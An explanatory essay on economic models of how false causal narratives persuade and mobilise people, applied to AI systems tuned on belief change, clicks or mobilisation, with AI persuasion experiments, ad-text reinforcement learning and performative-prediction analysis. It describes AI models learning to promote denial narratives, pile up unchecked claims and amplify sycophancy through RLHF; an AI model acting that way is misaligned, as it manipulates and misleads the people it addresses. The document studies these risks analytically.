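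False stories can create less correlation between unrelated variables when those variables are yes-or-no. If each variable is true half the time, the largest false correlation a chain of n variables can produce is (1 − 1/(n − 1))^(n − 1). That is 1/4 for three variables (the paper's text gives 1/3, but its formula gives 1/4), and it never exceeds about 0.37 however long the chain. The four-row table can reach 1/3 because its intermediate variable is true only a quarter of the time. With more than three yes-or-no variables, the economists suspect that models with other shapes could produce larger false correlations than chains do.

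Without the audience's check, an analyst with a single regression equation and only three variables could push the false correlation close to 0.71 by controlling for something that the supposed cause affects. But the predicted spread of the outcome would then be far too large, so anyone who looked at the outcome alone would see that something was wrong. A chain gets every spread right, and with only five variables it can produce a false correlation above 0.71.

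The possible size of the error therefore depends on how many links an audience will accept. With one intermediate variable, the limit is (1 + r)/2, where r is the true correlation, so the error can already be large when r is zero. Each further link raises the limit by less than the one before, but with enough links a false story can suggest any correlation below 1. The paper leaves open which small set of extra tests would restrain an analyst like this.

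### How far a story that fits can move a belief

The people in both models use a story to interpret the data, with no earlier opinion to constrain them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives each person a *prior*, which is how likely she thought each possibility before seeing the data, and a *default account* of how the data came about. A persuader who has seen the same data and cannot change them offers another account. The person adopts it only if its *fit*, the probability it assigns to the data, is at least as high as that of her default account.

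Suppose a voter thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a new policing policy works. Under her own account, the probability that crime would fall was 0.5, and crime then falls. A campaigner wants to convince her that the policy works. His boldest story is that crime was certain to fall if the policy worked and could not have fallen otherwise. If she accepted this, she would be certain that the policy works. But under his story, the probability that crime would fall was only 0.3, so she rejects it because her own account fits better.

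To match her account, the campaigner has to concede that crime might have fallen anyway. If he puts the chance of that at 2/7, his story has a fit of 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5. She accepts it, and her belief that the policy works rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

No story that fits as well as her own can take her higher. By Bayes' rule, her new belief in a possibility is her prior multiplied by the probability that the story gives the data if that possibility is true, divided by the story's fit. The probability cannot be more than 1, and the fit cannot be lower than that of her default account, so

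new belief ≤ prior / fit of the default account

This limit protects people only from conclusions they already found unlikely. The voter's prior that the policy does not work was 0.7, and 0.7/0.5 is more than 1, so an opposing campaigner can make her certain that it does not work. He might argue that a policy that worked would have led the police to record more crime, so the fall in recorded crime proves that it failed. His story has a fit of 0.7, which is higher than the fit of her own account.

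The limit can also disappear as the record grows. Suppose crime falls again the next year. Under her account, the two falls are independent and each has probability 0.5, so together they have probability 0.25. The bold story that she rejected after one year still has a fit of 0.3, which is now higher, so she accepts it and becomes certain that the policy works.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if people are open to any interpretation of ambiguous data, enough of it lets a persuader bring them to any belief that the unambiguous facts have not ruled out. More data with an agreed meaning reduces what the persuader can make them believe, and enough of it leaves no room for persuasion. A long, noisy economic record, which people can interpret in many ways, therefore protects them less against false stories than a few facts whose meaning nobody disputes.

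Even people who already have the true account can be misled. In one example from the paper, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. In truth, each company had the same unknown chance of success, and an investor who knows this gives the sixth company a 57 per cent chance. A persuader says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter. This raises the investor's forecast to 80 per cent. The true account gives the exact sequence of results a probability of 1.7 per cent and the false one gives it 8.3 per cent, so the investor prefers the false one. The persuader has an advantage because he can look at the results before choosing when the supposed change happened.

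Comparing how well different accounts fit the data can still expose some false stories that would survive a check of single variables. In the four-row table, the chain story predicts a combination that never occurs and gets the frequencies of others wrong. If the table held 20 observations, five of each kind, they would be about 14 times as probable under the true account as under the chain story. A listener would notice the difference only if she looked at whole rows and somebody had offered her the true account to compare.

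### When several stories compete

Competition between persuaders also limits how far beliefs move. In the policing example, a rival could say that crime was bound to fall whatever the police did. This story, which resembles a denial narrative, has the highest possible fit, 1, and leaves the voter's belief at 0.3. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that with two or more persuaders there is always an equilibrium in which people keep the beliefs they started with. Competition tends to stop people from learning anything from the data, which limits the influence of true stories as well as false ones.

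That result assumes the persuaders already know the data. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina (2024) studies a persuader who must speak before the event or without knowing what the listener has seen. This persuader can spread several contradictory stories in advance. The listener has no default account and adopts whichever story best fits what she then observes.

In her example, voters hear two stories before an election. One is that the count is almost always right. The other is that officials will nearly always deny a certain candidate victory if he really wins, and will declare a result at random if he really loses. A voter who gives the candidate a 70 per cent chance of really winning accepts the first story if officials declare him the winner and the second if they don't. Her belief that he really won rises to more than 99 per cent in the first case and to 82 per cent in the second. A voter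 who starts at 30 per cent accepts the second story if officials declare him the winner and the first if they don't, and her belief falls below 1 per cent in both cases. A voter who used the same story for both results could not become more convinced after either one, because her possible new beliefs would have to average out to her old one.

Aina also shows that a persuader can succeed only if the best fits for all possible events add up to at least 1, where the best fit for an event is the highest that any story leading to the desired belief could have. (She states this condition in an equivalent form, as a limit on the harmonic mean of how far beliefs move.) For a voter with a prior of 0.3, the best fit of a story leading to a higher belief p is 0.3/p. If crime can only rise or fall, 0.3/p + 0.3/p must be at least 1, so the campaigner can raise the voter's belief to as much as 0.6, double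 the prior, whichever way crime goes. With three possible events the limit is 0.9, and with four there is no limit.

Adding one more possible event removes the limit in every case, even if that event never happens. Suppose people believe that a secret memo might come to light. Each story can then be written to give the memo some probability, which lowers the story's fit with the events that the other stories are meant to explain, so the stories no longer interfere with each other. But if the listener has a default account, stories spread in advance can achieve no more than a story told afterwards, and the default account's fit again limits how far her beliefs can move.

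Surveys from the 2020 US presidential election are consistent with this theory. Aina cites work by Persily and Stewart showing that the gap between Democrats and Republicans in trust that their own vote would be counted accurately grew from about 11 percentage points before the election to about 52 after it. Donald Trump had spent months saying that postal voting was open to fraud. But the losing side loses confidence after most elections, although the gap was much wider in 2020 than in earlier years. People may also prefer an account because they like its conclusion. The surveys cannot separate these causes from the one the theory proposes.

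Persuaders are even less constrained when they can tailor a story to each person, which chatbots make easy. A public message has to work for people with different priors and default accounts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give examples in which a persuader can convince two people with separate private messages but not with any single message sent to both.

### Which limits cap the harm

The upper limit on how often good policy is in place sets the least harm that false stories do in the long run, not the most. The guarantee that good policy is in place some of the time does limit the harm, but only weakly, because that share of time could be arbitrarily small. The model gives an exact share only when the set of labels and the preferences for the policies are fixed, and persuasive messages could change both. The share is also an average over many governments, so a campaign that used a persuasion-tuned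 model to spread the denial narrative after a long run of good policy would still gain the full benefit.

If an audience rejected stories with more than one intermediate step, the correlation formula would limit how far they could be misled. Otherwise, the formula only describes how the possible error grows with the number of steps.

The fit limit can protect a person when she hears a story only if she already has an explanation that fits the facts reasonably well, and the facts are few or have an agreed meaning. The persuader must also be unable to invent data or change her prior by other means. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that a persuader who could also set the prior could make people believe anything. These conditions depend on the audience and the public record, so a developer cannot ensure them by training a model differently.

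The limit also assumes that people choose between stories by how well each fits the record. In the mobilisation model people don't, and a story that fits badly can win if it rouses enough support. The limit would constrain an AI system tuned on audience response only to the extent that the response its developer measures depends on fit.

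## What the system is tuned to maximise

A developer can score a model by how much it changes people's beliefs, how long it keeps their attention or how many of them it gets to act. In the tax example, the choice of score can determine which narrative the model learns to promote. In the long run, all three winning platforms mobilise equally, but supporters are most confident of a working public service under the true narrative. A model that could argue for any of the three and was scored on readers' confidence would therefore end up telling the truth. Just after the long spell of high taxes, denial and the truth inspire equal confidence, but denial mobilises people much more. Scoring the model on confidence would then favour neither, while scoring it on mobilisation would favour denial.

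Scoring the system on confidence instead of mobilisation does not help once the client has settled on low taxes, which always need a false narrative in this model. For a given policy and coalition, the propensity is the same whichever story the campaign tells, so the story that inspires the most confidence is also the most mobilising. The two scores favour different stories only if the system can choose what to argue for or whom to address, or if a message can make people readier to act without changing what they expect.

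### Hope as a measure of engagement

Engagement covers clicks, reading time and return visits. In *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2025) model a news outlet that tries to maximise engagement. They assume that people keep returning to an outlet that leaves them hopeful.

A reader in the model has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world. For example, she may have to decide whether to develop a product without knowing whether anyone wants it. The outlet gives her a report about the state, which it may slant, and a narrative about what determines the outcome. In the true narrative, both the state and her action affect the outcome. In the *empowering* narrative only her action does, in the *fatalistic* narrative only the state does, and in the *denial* narrative neither does.

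The reader knows how reliable the reports are and discounts them accordingly. Her mistakes come from the narrative, which she fits to the record of what everyone did and what happened to them. If she accepts the empowering narrative, she looks up how often people who acted succeeded, and ignores the state they acted in. The outlet picks the combination of reports and narrative that maximises the payoff she expects, on average. Eliaz and Spiegler treat this as a stand-in for engagement, not as a measure of how well off she is. They add that the outlet need not foresee these effects, because it could react to past engagement data, perhaps with a learning algorithm. A developer who tunes a language model on clicks does much the same.

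An outlet that has to tell the true narrative gains nothing by slanting its reports. Its readers have the right causal model and know how far to trust what they read, so the outcomes they expect match, on average, the outcomes they get. Those outcomes are best when readers know the state of the world and can act on it, so accurate reports also give them the highest expectations.

### The American dream

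The paper's main example, "the American dream", is about an aspiring entrepreneur. Developing a product costs her $200, and there is demand for it half the time. Being first to market earns her $900 if there is demand and nothing if there isn't. Demand attracts rivals, so if she invests, she has a one in two chance of being first when there is demand and is certain to be first when there is none.

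With accurate reports and the true narrative, she invests only when there is demand. When she does, her expected gain is $250 (half of $900, minus the $200), which averages to $125 over good times and bad.

Now suppose the outlet also reports demand half the time when there is none, and tells her that being first depends only on her own effort. She knows that two-thirds of its reports of demand are true. In the record, people who invested came first two-thirds of the time, but that figure includes those who entered markets without demand and had no rivals. She multiplies the two and gets a 4/9 chance of being first in a market with demand, which is worth $400, or $200 after costs. Since the outlet reports demand three-quarters of the time, she expects to gain $150 on average. Her real chance after a report of demand is 1/3, so her real average gain is $75.

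| | Accurate reports | Slanted reports |
|---|---|---|
| True narrative | Expects $125, gets $125 | Expects $75, gets $75 |
| Empowering narrative | Expects $125, gets $125 | Expects $150, gets $75 |

Slanted reports and the false narrative raise an investor's hopes only when used together. If the reports are accurate, people invest only when there is demand, so the record of past investors already gives the right chance of success, and a narrative that leaves out demand does no harm. If the reports are slanted but she believes the true narrative, her hopes don't rise because she allows for the slant, but she makes worse decisions.

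The trick also works only if rivals make a big enough difference to her chance of being first. If demand cut that chance only to 80 per cent, the difference would be worth $180, less than the cost of investing, and no combination of reports and narrative would do better than the truth.

### When the truth gives the most hope

Which false narrative can beat the truth depends on what people care about. The empowering narrative works in cases like the entrepreneur's, where the state affects how much success is worth and acting only adds a cost. The fatalistic narrative works where the value of an outcome depends on what people did, as in the paper's policing example. The police guard one of two sectors and succeed if criminals turn up there, but criminals partly shift to the unguarded sector. Suppose outside conditions and police deployment have equal influence on where crime happens. With the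 true narrative and accurate warnings, people expect the police to be in the right place half the time, and they are. If the outlet gives the wrong warning a quarter of the time and attributes the location of crime entirely to outside conditions, people expect success 56 per cent of the time, but the police are in the right place only 37.5 per cent of the time.

No combination beats the truth when people value the outcome equally regardless of the state and their own actions. Every narrative matches the overall frequency of good outcomes in the record, so in this case people's average hopes cannot exceed what they actually get. The tax question has this form if everybody wants the public service equally and dislikes the tax equally. An outlet selling hope to such a public would do best with the truth, as long as the service was worth the tax. In the mobilisation model, denial would still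 win part of the time if the same public were easier to mobilise for low taxes.

The model assumes that hope attracts people, but bad news attracts them too. Eliaz and Spiegler reply that people often read bad news for the drama, and that a gloomy story can be hopeful when it blames bad decisions, because better decisions could put things right. But clicks don't separate drama from hope, so the model is a guide to what a click-tuned system would write only where hope drives most clicks.

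### One record and a mixed audience

False narratives do better when people differ. Suppose people's costs of developing the product are spread evenly between $0 and $900. Everyone relies on the same record of who succeeded, whichever outlet they follow. A platform that controls all the outlets can offer several combinations of reports and narrative and let each person pick their favourite.

In this example, Eliaz and Spiegler find that the platform can do no better than to offer two false narratives and no information. People with costs below about $245 accept the empowering narrative and always invest. Everyone else accepts the denial narrative and never invests. Those who never invest get nothing, but they expect $92 on average because about 20 per cent of the whole population comes first and they think their own inaction makes no difference to their chances.

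Competing outlets, each too small to affect the record, would give the true narrative and accurate reports to people with costs below $300. The rest would choose the fatalistic narrative and never invest. If outlets could tell only the true narrative, everyone with costs below $450 would invest when there was demand. The averages below cover the whole population.

| Supply of stories | Who invests | Average hope | Average real gain |
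|---|---|---|---|
| True narrative only | Costs below $450, when there is demand | $56 | $56 |
| Competing outlets | Costs below $300, when there is demand | $100 | $50 |
| One platform | Costs below $245, always | $126 | $28 |

The platform produces more hope because it takes into account its own effect on the record. When the first investor to enter a dead market succeeds, her success encourages the people who stay at home. A small outlet has no reason to consider those people, so it gives its investors accurate news. Two-thirds of the population still end up with a false narrative. The platform's extreme result depends on how costs are distributed, and under other distributions some people choose the true narrative from its menu.

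Competition between media outlets can make informative reporting harder to sustain. Panova (2026), in *Media market structure and confirmatory news*, finds this effect in a model where outlets confirm what people already think in order to appear competent, and where people's prior opinions are vague.

*News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) describes how online news providers use data on individual readers to tailor what each reader sees. A chatbot can do this within a single product. If its developer tunes it on each user's own response, the chatbot resembles a competing outlet more than the platform, because the score doesn't count how one user's choices affect the record that others rely on.

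### Whether belief and action move together

Persuasion experiments usually measure belief change as a shift in agreement with a policy. The mobilisation formula uses a slightly different belief, about whether the policy will work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that measured policy agreement and a fourth on donations. In all, 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

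In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Most of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching on the AI's methods, but the AI still moved people 4.1 points further than they did.

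The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to their message length and typing speed. Its information density also fell, from about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, information density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. People could barely tell when a persuader got facts wrong.

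This suggests that tuning a system to maximise belief change would favour stories with many figures, whether or not the figures are right. A false narrative can easily include them, since coalition D's speech about inequality consists entirely of figures. The researchers' fact-checking system examined claims one at a time, so its results do not show whether the causal story connecting them was sound.

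The fourth experiment compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Afterwards, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to the control group, the AI increased the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points and the canvassers by 6.6. The AI's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve, which is closer to the meaning of belief in the mobilisation formula. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, they detected neither effect. The AI's effect on policy opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

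That study measured opinions and donations in separate experiments, so it cannot show whether they change together. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. On average, support for the petitions rose, and signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

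With so few conditions, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, and the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing. The result for factual argument is more informative, because facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix strategies.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. The mobilisation formula predicts the second pattern, because the same rise in belief brings out more people where propensity is higher. But one of the best strategies, which added 21.2 points, only helped people plan when and how they would act. A model tuned on mobilisation may therefore learn to rouse people without any causal story, true or false.

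### What companies and campaigns measure

Advertising offers a well-documented case of tuning on real audience response. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a model that suggests new wording for ads on Facebook. Advertisers had often run the same ad with several texts, keeping the image and target audience fixed. The team at Meta, Facebook's owner, paired these texts and trained a reward model to recognise which one in each pair had drawn clicks from a larger share of viewers. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise

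predicted click score − β × KL penalty − α × length

where β and α are weights that the developers set. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the ad is true. The length penalty was there because the model otherwise wrote ads that were too long. A developer who rewarded belief change might leave it out, since longer messages have room for more claims.

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 US advertisers. Advertisers using AdLlama got clicks on about 3.3 per cent of views, compared with 3.1 per cent for those using a model trained only to imitate good ads. Advertisers chose which suggestions to run, so a person checked each text before the public saw it. Meta trained AdLlama in a single round on old ads, and never on responses to its own writing.

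Meta's researchers would have preferred to maximise purchases, but purchases are so rare that the data are much noisier. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a model tuned on live click feedback and deployed on a large shopping platform. *RELATE* (2026), another system for writing ads, includes the rate at which viewers become customers in its reward.

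It is harder to tell what chatbots used in politics are tuned to maximise. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns in the US midterms used chatbots to text voters, sometimes to persuade them. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group backing the liberal candidate sent texts from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million voters whom it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, according to *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026). Convos, the company behind that assistant, builds its bots from a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points (Deseret News, 2026). The bots therefore pass on the campaign's existing stories rather than search for the ones voters respond to.

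Campaigns do get some feedback from voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that record what each voter wants so that campaigns can use it in later messages. One vendor told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply and that 10 to 20 per cent of those people exchange ten or more texts. Tuning a model on these long conversations would therefore use data from at most 2 per cent of the people contacted, who are unlikely to be typical voters.

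The closest match in politics to a persuasion-tuned model comes from message testing. Grow Progress, which published *Launch Campaigns Proven to Persuade*, sells a tool that drafts messages with generative AI. It also sells randomised trials that measure which messages persuade. In its *From Risk to Winning Strategy*, a progressive group in Wisconsin describes using the trials in a state Supreme Court election. A campaign that tested AI drafts in these trials and kept the most persuasive one would be doing best-of-k selection with real people instead of a reward model.

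None of these accounts describes a campaign that trained a model's weights on voters' responses. Some campaigns may have done so without disclosing it, since vendors told NPR that their clients are not keen to go public.

| Metric | Type of story it should favour | Evidence that the metric is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change | Stories for the client's position that fit the record well enough to be accepted; in experiments, stories with many checkable claims, accurate or not | Researchers have trained reward models on it; Grow Progress sells trials of persuasive messages |
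| Engagement, if hope drives it | Empowering stories with slanted good news for people willing to act; fatalistic or denial stories for people who are not | Jiang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tuned advertising models on clicks, though clicks may reflect drama more than hope |
| Mobilisation | Denial and exclusionary stories where people are easier to rouse for the policy that fails; appeals to existing supporters, with or without a causal story | *RELATE* rewards conversions in advertising; no documented case in the 2026 campaigns |

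## Whether a trained model behaves like a competing political platform

A campaign that tuned an AI model on mobilisation might not want to spread false stories, but in the benchmark model its intentions would make no difference. False narratives win there through selection alone, because whatever raises the most support takes power. Eliaz and colleagues imagine ambitious political entrepreneurs who keep proposing new combinations of policy and narrative, but their equations don't depend on ambition. Any process that kept picking the most mobilising option would have the same effect. Training on audience response is roughly such a process, though it differs in ways that change the result.

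### Selection without intent

The process starts with a record in which every possible platform has governed at least a little. In each period, people form their beliefs from the record so far, and the platform that mobilises the most support takes power. Its period in office then joins the record with the same weight as each earlier one, so after t periods the newest result counts for 1/(t + 1) of the record. Eliaz and colleagues prove (Proposition 6) that the shares of policies and coalitions approach those of the equilibrium, whatever the starting record.

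In the tax example, high taxes with the true narrative can always raise 2.4, so no platform wins with less, and high taxes must keep returning. Each return improves the statistics behind the false narratives, but by less as the record grows, and the largest lead they can gain over the true narrative shrinks to zero. In the long run, every platform that still wins raises 2.4, which is possible under only one mix of policies and coalitions.

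All of this can happen without anyone knowing which narrative is false. But a training loop produces the same result only if its score measures mobilisation, the model generates the relevant stories, the audience's beliefs follow the current public record, and selection continues as that record changes.

### What a training loop selects

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard loop for training on human feedback, in which the reward model learns from people's preferences between two responses to the same prompt.

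A campaign's prompt would normally fix the policy and the coalition, so training would compare only the narratives for that platform. For group 2 and low taxes, training would favor denial, because arguing for low taxes requires a false narrative and group 2 has no successes of its own to cite. For group 1 and high taxes, it would favor the truth. A model with a single client therefore behaves like one platform, and the competition between platforms happens outside it. Only a model free to choose what to argue for could reproduce the whole equilibrium mix.

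Mobilisation adds up support across a coalition, so large and active groups count for more. A reward model trained on comparisons instead predicts what a typical rater prefers, and its score counts a rater who never votes as much as one who marches every week. Records of real turnout or donations would measure mobilisation better, but they are much harder to collect.

The range of stories is less of an obstacle, because language models learn from a great deal of political writing, which contains plenty of denial and blame. Still, training can reward only what the model writes. A story that appears once in a million drafts has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in ten thousand. Training should therefore favour familiar false narratives first, and might never reinforce an unusual one unless somebody prompted the model for it.

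The biggest difference from the economists' process concerns the public record. A reward model's scores don't change until somebody retrains it. Simulated voters like El and Zou's have the same limitation, because they can draw only on what their underlying language model learned in training.

A developer can estimate which way training will first push the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines why models trained on human preferences become more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. It shows that, to a first approximation, agreement becomes more common if the starting model's responses that agree with the user score higher on average than those that don't.

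The same arithmetic works for false narratives. If the record is 90 per cent truth, 5 per cent denial and 5 per cent the exclusionary narrative, denial raises 3.6, the exclusionary narrative about 3.0 and the truth 2.4, so training pushes towards the false narratives. If the record is 50 per cent truth and 25 per cent each of the other two, denial raises about 2.0 and the exclusionary narrative about 2.1, and the same training pushes towards the truth.

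Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop agreement from increasing. A developer could penalise false narratives similarly, but would first need to recognise them automatically, which is hard when every figure in a text is accurate.

### How far a KL penalty holds the model back

With a KL penalty, the ideal result of training is

π*(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

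where π0(x) is the probability that the starting model writes text x, r(x) is the text's score, β is the weight on the penalty, and ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) calls this *exponential tilting*. The formula follows from the fact that, at the optimum, shifting a little probability from one text to another can't bring any gain. The score minus β times the logarithm of π*(x)/π0(x) must therefore be the same for every text.

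The figures below come from a new calculation that combines this formula with the tax example, not from Eliaz and colleagues. Suppose one model can choose freely among the three winning platforms, and each platform governs as often as the model promotes it. The starting model promotes the true platform 90 per cent of the time and each false one 5 per cent. If T, D and E are the shares of the model's promotion that go to truth, denial and the exclusionary narrative, the platforms' scores are 2.4, 4T and 3.2T/(T + E) respectively. The mix determines the record, which determines the scores, so the long-run result is a *fixed point*, a mix whose scores lead training to reproduce it.

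| Weight β | True | Denial | Exclusionary | Service works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 5% | 5% | 72% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 10.7% | 7.7% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 67.9% | 18.3% | 13.8% | 54% |
| Close to 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 48% |

As the penalty shrinks to zero, the mix approaches the economists' equilibrium. A larger penalty preserves more truth only because the starting model was mostly truthful. If that model had promoted the truth 30 per cent of the time and each false narrative 35 per cent, a penalty weight of 1 would keep the truth at about 43 per cent, lower than with no penalty.

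The penalty also stops working in the long run if the developer measures drift from the latest model instead of the original one. Suppose the weight is 1, each round of training starts from the previous round's model, and the record always reflects the latest mix. The truth's share falls from 90 per cent to 78, 65 and 59 in the first three rounds and eventually settles at 60, the same level as with no penalty. A developer who updates a campaign model many times could easily do this without intending to weaken the penalty.

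### Training once on an old record

These fixed points assume that the developer keeps retraining the model as the record changes. If the developer instead trains it only once, after a long period in which every government set high taxes, denial raises 4.0, the exclusionary narrative 3.2 and the truth 2.4. A model trained without a penalty would then promote denial every time, however badly low taxes turned out.

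With a weight of 1, the trained model would promote the truth 71 per cent of the time, denial 20 per cent and the exclusionary narrative 9 per cent. With a weight of 0.2, it would promote denial 98 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent at the fixed point with the same weight. So denial stayed low at the fixed point mostly because the record changed, and a model trained once doesn't have that limit.

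Retraining would not correct the model right away. In the tax example's first cycle, false narratives kept their lead for 40 periods after low taxes began to fail. A developer who collected new audience responses after each of those periods would keep finding that a false narrative scored best. People who gave more weight to recent results would turn against denial sooner.

An election campaign is close to the case where a model is trained only once, because it usually ends before anyone can see what the winner's policy does, so the false story has to persuade voters only until election day.

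### Retraining on results the model helped to cause

Computer scientists study a similar loop, which they call *performative prediction*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the new data already reflect the old model's decisions.

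A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it produces. These are usually different models. The mixes in the table are performatively stable because each round of training treats the record as fixed, even though the model's output will change it.

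Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the data change only slightly when the model changes, and if the function that measures the model's errors is smooth and curved enough. If any one of these conditions is not met, retraining can fail to converge.

Hardt (2026) considers the case of strong model influence in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, using the example of a video platform that displays a video more prominently when it predicts a long watch time, which makes the prediction come true. In the simplest case, each unit of predicted watch time adds a fixed amount to actual watch time. Retraining settles if that amount is smaller than 1 plus a penalty on large predictions. If the amount is 1.5, errors grow by half in every round without a penalty, but shrink by a quarter with a penalty of 1.

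In the tax example, feedback runs the other way, because the record supports a false narrative less when the model promotes it more often. Strong feedback can still keep the model from settling. Suppose people judge only by what has happened since the last round of training, and the first round uses a record of nothing but high taxes. With a weight of 1, the truth's share goes to 71, then 85, then 80 per cent before settling at 82. With a weight of 0.2, it jumps between about 1 and 100 per cent forever. The model promotes denial until the service fails, then returns to the truth until denial becomes attractive again.

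A longer memory removes these swings. If every round adds to the record instead of replacing it, even with a weight of 0.2 the truth makes up about 67 per cent of the record after five rounds, close to its long-run share of 68 per cent. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) gives conditions for convergence when people's response depends on their current situation as well as on the latest model. Brown and colleagues were interested in cases where some groups learn about a new model sooner than others, just as some voters notice a failing service sooner.

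Other researchers have extended the theory to reinforcement learning, which is closer to how developers tune language models. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers systems whose deployment changes the rewards. It proves that repeated training with a regularising term converges if the environment responds smoothly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends this to environments that also depend on their own past, as a public record does.

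Hardt optimistically concludes from his results that if 90 per cent of what makes people click is the platform's own ranking and 10 per cent is the quality of the item, suitably regularised retraining will eventually rank items by quality. He calls the part of people's response that doesn't depend on the model the *stable signal*.

In politics, however, the stable signal may be what people like rather than what is true. Group 2's fondness for low taxes doesn't depend on the model either, so retraining could just as well recover that preference. Whether retraining favours the policy that works depends on how much of the audience's response comes from seeing results.

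The starting model can change too, because new language models learn partly from text that earlier ones wrote. Hardt shows that if 80 per cent of each round's training text comes from the previous model and 20 per cent is fresh human text, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by a fifth each round, leaving about 11 per cent after ten rounds. If developers instead keep all the old text and add to it in the same proportions, halving the remaining gap takes about 32 times as many rounds. His calculation treats human writing as fixed. If people repeat a narrative that they first met in a chatbot's message, fresh human text will also contain it, and training on that text will no longer return the model to where it was.

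### One model for every side, or several in competition

A developer whose model wrote for every party could take into account how the model affects the record. In the tax example, if no rival could step in, a developer who wanted the highest long-run average mobilisation would promote the truth 80 per cent of the time and denial 20 per cent, and never use the exclusionary narrative. Mobilisation would average 2.56, against 2.4 in the economists' equilibrium, and the service would work 64 per cent of the time instead of 48. The developer would use denial sparingly because each use weakens the record that makes denial persuasive.

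This is the performatively optimal mix, but ordinary retraining would not find it, and it would not survive competition. When the truth has an 80 per cent share, denial raises 3.2, so any rival could win by using denial more. But a single supplier isn't always safer. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model of news outlets, the single platform that allowed for its effect on the record left people worse off than competing outlets did.

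A general-purpose chatbot that serves all sides would probably work differently, because its users choose what to ask for. It could learn to write denial for users who want low taxes and the truth for users who want high taxes. How often each narrative appeared would then depend mostly on who its users were rather than on its training. If it also learned to agree with what its users already believed, as in Shapira and colleagues' analysis, it could keep several narratives going at once without making any of them dominant.

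Several competing models come closer to the economists' picture. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes competitors who share one population from those who have separate populations that also react to the other competitors' actions. Parties in a national election share one population, while regional parties that follow each other's campaigns are more like the second kind. The review *Performative Prediction* (2023) reports that competitors who retrain at the same time reach a stable point under suitable conditions.

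If each party had its own model, each model would learn the most rousing story for that party's policy, and voters would choose among those stories. The true narrative would survive only if some party was willing to campaign for high taxes. Eliaz and colleagues guarantee that some party does by assuming that anyone can propose any platform. Real parties may be slower to take up an unpopular policy, and a better writing tool doesn't give them a reason to adopt one.

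In the economists' theory, the most mobilising platform takes over at once. Real campaigns take time to discover which story works, and some never do. Models tuned for persuasion could shorten that search and make politics more like the theory. The long-run shares would stay the same, but each false story would spread sooner after the record made it attractive.

### A model trained to persuade another model

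Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small language model to persuade and compared persuasive models with *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory of strategic communication from the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow. In this theory, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and a rational receiver who knows the rule draws the right conclusions from what the sender reveals.

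Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a policy works and will support it if that chance reaches 50 per cent. A sender who reveals everything wins her support 30 per cent of the time. If the sender instead reports "it works" whenever the policy works and also in three-sevenths of the cases when it doesn't, the voter hears that report 60 per cent of the time. Half of those reports are true, which is just enough to persuade her. Her beliefs are still right on average. A false narrative instead gives people the wrong causal model.

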